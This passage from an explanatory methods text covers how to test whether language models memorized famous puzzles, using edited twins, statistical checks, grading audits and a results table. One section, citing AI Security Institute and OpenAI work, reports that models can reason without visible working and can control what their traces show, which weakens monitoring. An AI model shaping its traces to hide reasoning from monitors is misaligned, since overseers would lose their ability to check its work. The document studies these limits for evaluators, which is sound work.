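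Fascendini and colleagues estimated this term at −3.85, so the edit multiplied the models' odds by a factor about 47 times smaller than it did people's. Their average scores imply a ratio of only about 22. Mixed-effects models tend to produce larger ratios because they compare odds within the same riddle and solver, while averaging over easy and hard riddles pulls the odds closer together.

The main regression for the models adjusts for how hard each pair of riddles is, but assumes that removing the trick has the same effect in every pair. Some edited riddles may be obvious and others confusing. If so, ten answers to the same edited riddle are less independent than the regression assumes, and the results look more certain than they are. The regression put the average effect 25 standard errors from zero, which is hard to believe with only 30 pairs. Letting the effect vary by pair would give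 a more cautious figure, but it probably wouldn't reverse the finding, since all nine models did worse on the edited riddles.

Leaving out an adjustment can also hide real differences. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. The standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points when adjusting for subject alone, and 1.30 when also adjusting for each question.

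Testing many models also risks false alarms. If nine models had no gap and the tests were independent, there would be about a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one would appear to have a gap at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes compared 15 pairs of models and found five significant differences before correcting for the number of tests, but only three remained significant afterward.

### Ceilings and floors

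Scores have a *ceiling* of 100%, so the test cannot distinguish between two models that solve every original, even if one finds them much easier. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 97.7% of Fascendini and colleagues' riddles, so even much better recall could have widened its gap by only 2.3 points.

Near a ceiling, gaps of equal size can mean different things. Suppose a second model in the invented experiment falls from 99% to 69%. It also loses 30 points, but its odds of success shrink by a factor of about 44, compared with six for the first model. A third model that falls from 65% to 35% loses 30 points too, but its odds shrink by a factor of about 3.4. Odds are unreliable at the extremes, because one more success would take the second model to 100% on the originals, where the odds are infinite. The choice between ratios and differences caused similar trouble with the chess scores, so an evaluator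 should report the raw percentages and check whether both measures support the same conclusion.

Scores also have a *floor*, so a model that solves 10% of the originals cannot lose more than 10 points, however much it relies on memory. On yes-or-no puzzles, a model that guesses scores about 50%, but a model that always recites the old answer scores zero on variants that change the answer. A score well below chance is therefore a sign of intrusions, provided the answer key is correct.

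The best remedy is to include original puzzles of varied difficulty. The evaluator should choose them before looking at the model's answers, because puzzles picked because the model solved them once will tend to show a drop even if it has memorized nothing. Xie and colleagues' memorization score needs a baseline on new puzzles for the same reason.

### Other explanations for a gap

The most common alternative explanation for the gap, besides memorization, is that the altered puzzles are harder than the originals. The best way to check this is to compare human scores on both versions. A second model that shows no sign of having seen the originals can also serve as a baseline.

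Some twins may be faulty or ambiguous. One of Fascendini and colleagues' edited riddles asks when Christmas ends, and the only accepted answer is December 25. A person who counts the twelve days of Christmas could reasonably name a day in January. Reviewers should look for such problems in all the pairs without knowing which ones the model failed, since checking only the failures would always shrink the gap. Suppose they remove eight pairs from the invented experiment, all of which had the model solving the original but failing the twin. The remaining split is 27 to 5, the McNemar statistic is still large at 15.1, and the gap falls from 30 points to about 24.

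A twin that differs from its original by a few words is unlikely to cause errors through its format, but a retold or generated puzzle may. Easy control questions in the same format can reveal this. The evaluator should also require the same form of answer on the originals and the twins, because picking from four options is a different task from writing a free answer.

Answers cut off by an output limit need their own category. If ten of the model's 40 failures on the twins were cut off, the gap is 30 points when all ten count as failures and 20 when all ten count as successes. If that range is too wide, the only real solution is to rerun those puzzles with a higher limit.

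Grading mistakes can widen or shrink a gap. Malek and colleagues had people grade the answers to their puzzles, but they also tested four language models as graders. They counted an answer as correct only if the model grader approved it in response to two separate questions. The model graders apparently rejected 12% to 80% of correct solutions, depending on the grader and the model being graded, but passed at most about 8% of wrong ones. (The paper's labels imply the reverse, but its percentages fit only if the larger ones are shares of the correct solutions, and the paper calls the automatic scores conservative.) The model graders often rejected reasoning that did not match the original puzzle's solution, so they may have recalled the famous answer themselves.

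Suppose a grader in the invented experiment rejects 30% of correct answers. If it does so on both versions, the scores become 63% and 42%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. If it does so only on the twins, the scores become 90% and 42%, and the gap grows to 48 points. A single overall error rate can hide this difference, so people should check a sample of answers from each version. Fascendini and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader and had a person independently mark 240 of the 5,400 responses. Agreement on accuracy was high, at 0.90 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

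The last alternative explanation is that the model was running without a reasoning mode. A gap in quick answers shows that those answers depend on familiarity, but the same model might solve the twins if it could reason before answering. The evaluator should run the same pairs in both settings and record how many reasoning tokens the model used, since default settings vary. Running both settings can be difficult. Fascendini and colleagues turned reasoning off for Qwen3.5 because its long responses kept exceeding the hosting service's time limit.

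Even after all these checks, the model may have treated an edited puzzle as the user's misquotation of the original, so evaluators should separately count answers that openly correct the question.

### Why a reasoning trace cannot settle the matter

A trace can show directly that a model is importing details from the original puzzle, for example when it mentions a cabbage in a puzzle that has none. A trace with no sign of the original is much weaker evidence that the model worked the answer out. If there is no trace at all, we also can't conclude that the model recited the answer.

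Models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing anything down. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. Both times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the models took. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

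A correct answer with no working does not prove recall, and it is weaker evidence of recall now than it used to be. It may weaken further, because in work at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better before further training also reason better without writing out their steps. They also found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their traces. A trace may therefore leave out steps that mattered or include steps that did not.

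Edited puzzles can still help when there is no reasoning trace. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models sometimes answered school math problems correctly when the researchers supplied none of the reasoning. To tell whether the models had memorized the answers or worked them out without writing the steps, the researchers changed the meaning of some questions and paraphrased others, much as evaluators edit and retell famous puzzles.

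### Reading the pattern of results

Four scores together can rule out several causes, although no single gap can identify one. Suppose the model in the invented experiment, which scored 90% on the originals, 80% on the retold originals and 60% on the edited twins, also solves 78 of 100 generated instances that people find about as hard as the originals. If most of its errors on the twins repeat the famous answers, its results are closest to the third row of the table.

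"High" and "low" are relative to how people or other models do on the same puzzles. Each conclusion is justified only if the evaluator has checked for other causes and the differences are too large to be due to chance.

| Originals | Retold | Edited | Generated | Conclusion the results allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | Success does not depend on the famous versions. The model may still use a practiced method for this type of puzzle. |
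| High | Low | Low | Low | The model probably relies on memorized solutions tied to the familiar wording. |
| High | High | Low, mostly with the original answers | High | The model can solve puzzles of this type, but familiar wording often leads it to the famous answer. |
| High | High | Low, mostly with the original answers | Low | The model probably recognizes the famous puzzle under new names and reuses its solution. It has shown little ability beyond that. |
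| High | High | Low, with varied wrong answers | High | Memorization is a weak explanation. The edited puzzles may be faulty or harder than intended. |
| High | High | High | Low | The model copes with changes to famous puzzles. The generated ones may be longer, or its method may work only on close relatives of the originals. |
| High | Low | High | High | The new names or notation are probably causing the errors. |
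| Low | High | High | High | The famous wording may be misleading the model, or the answer key for the originals may be wrong. |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The scores are too close to the floor to show whether the model relies on memory. |
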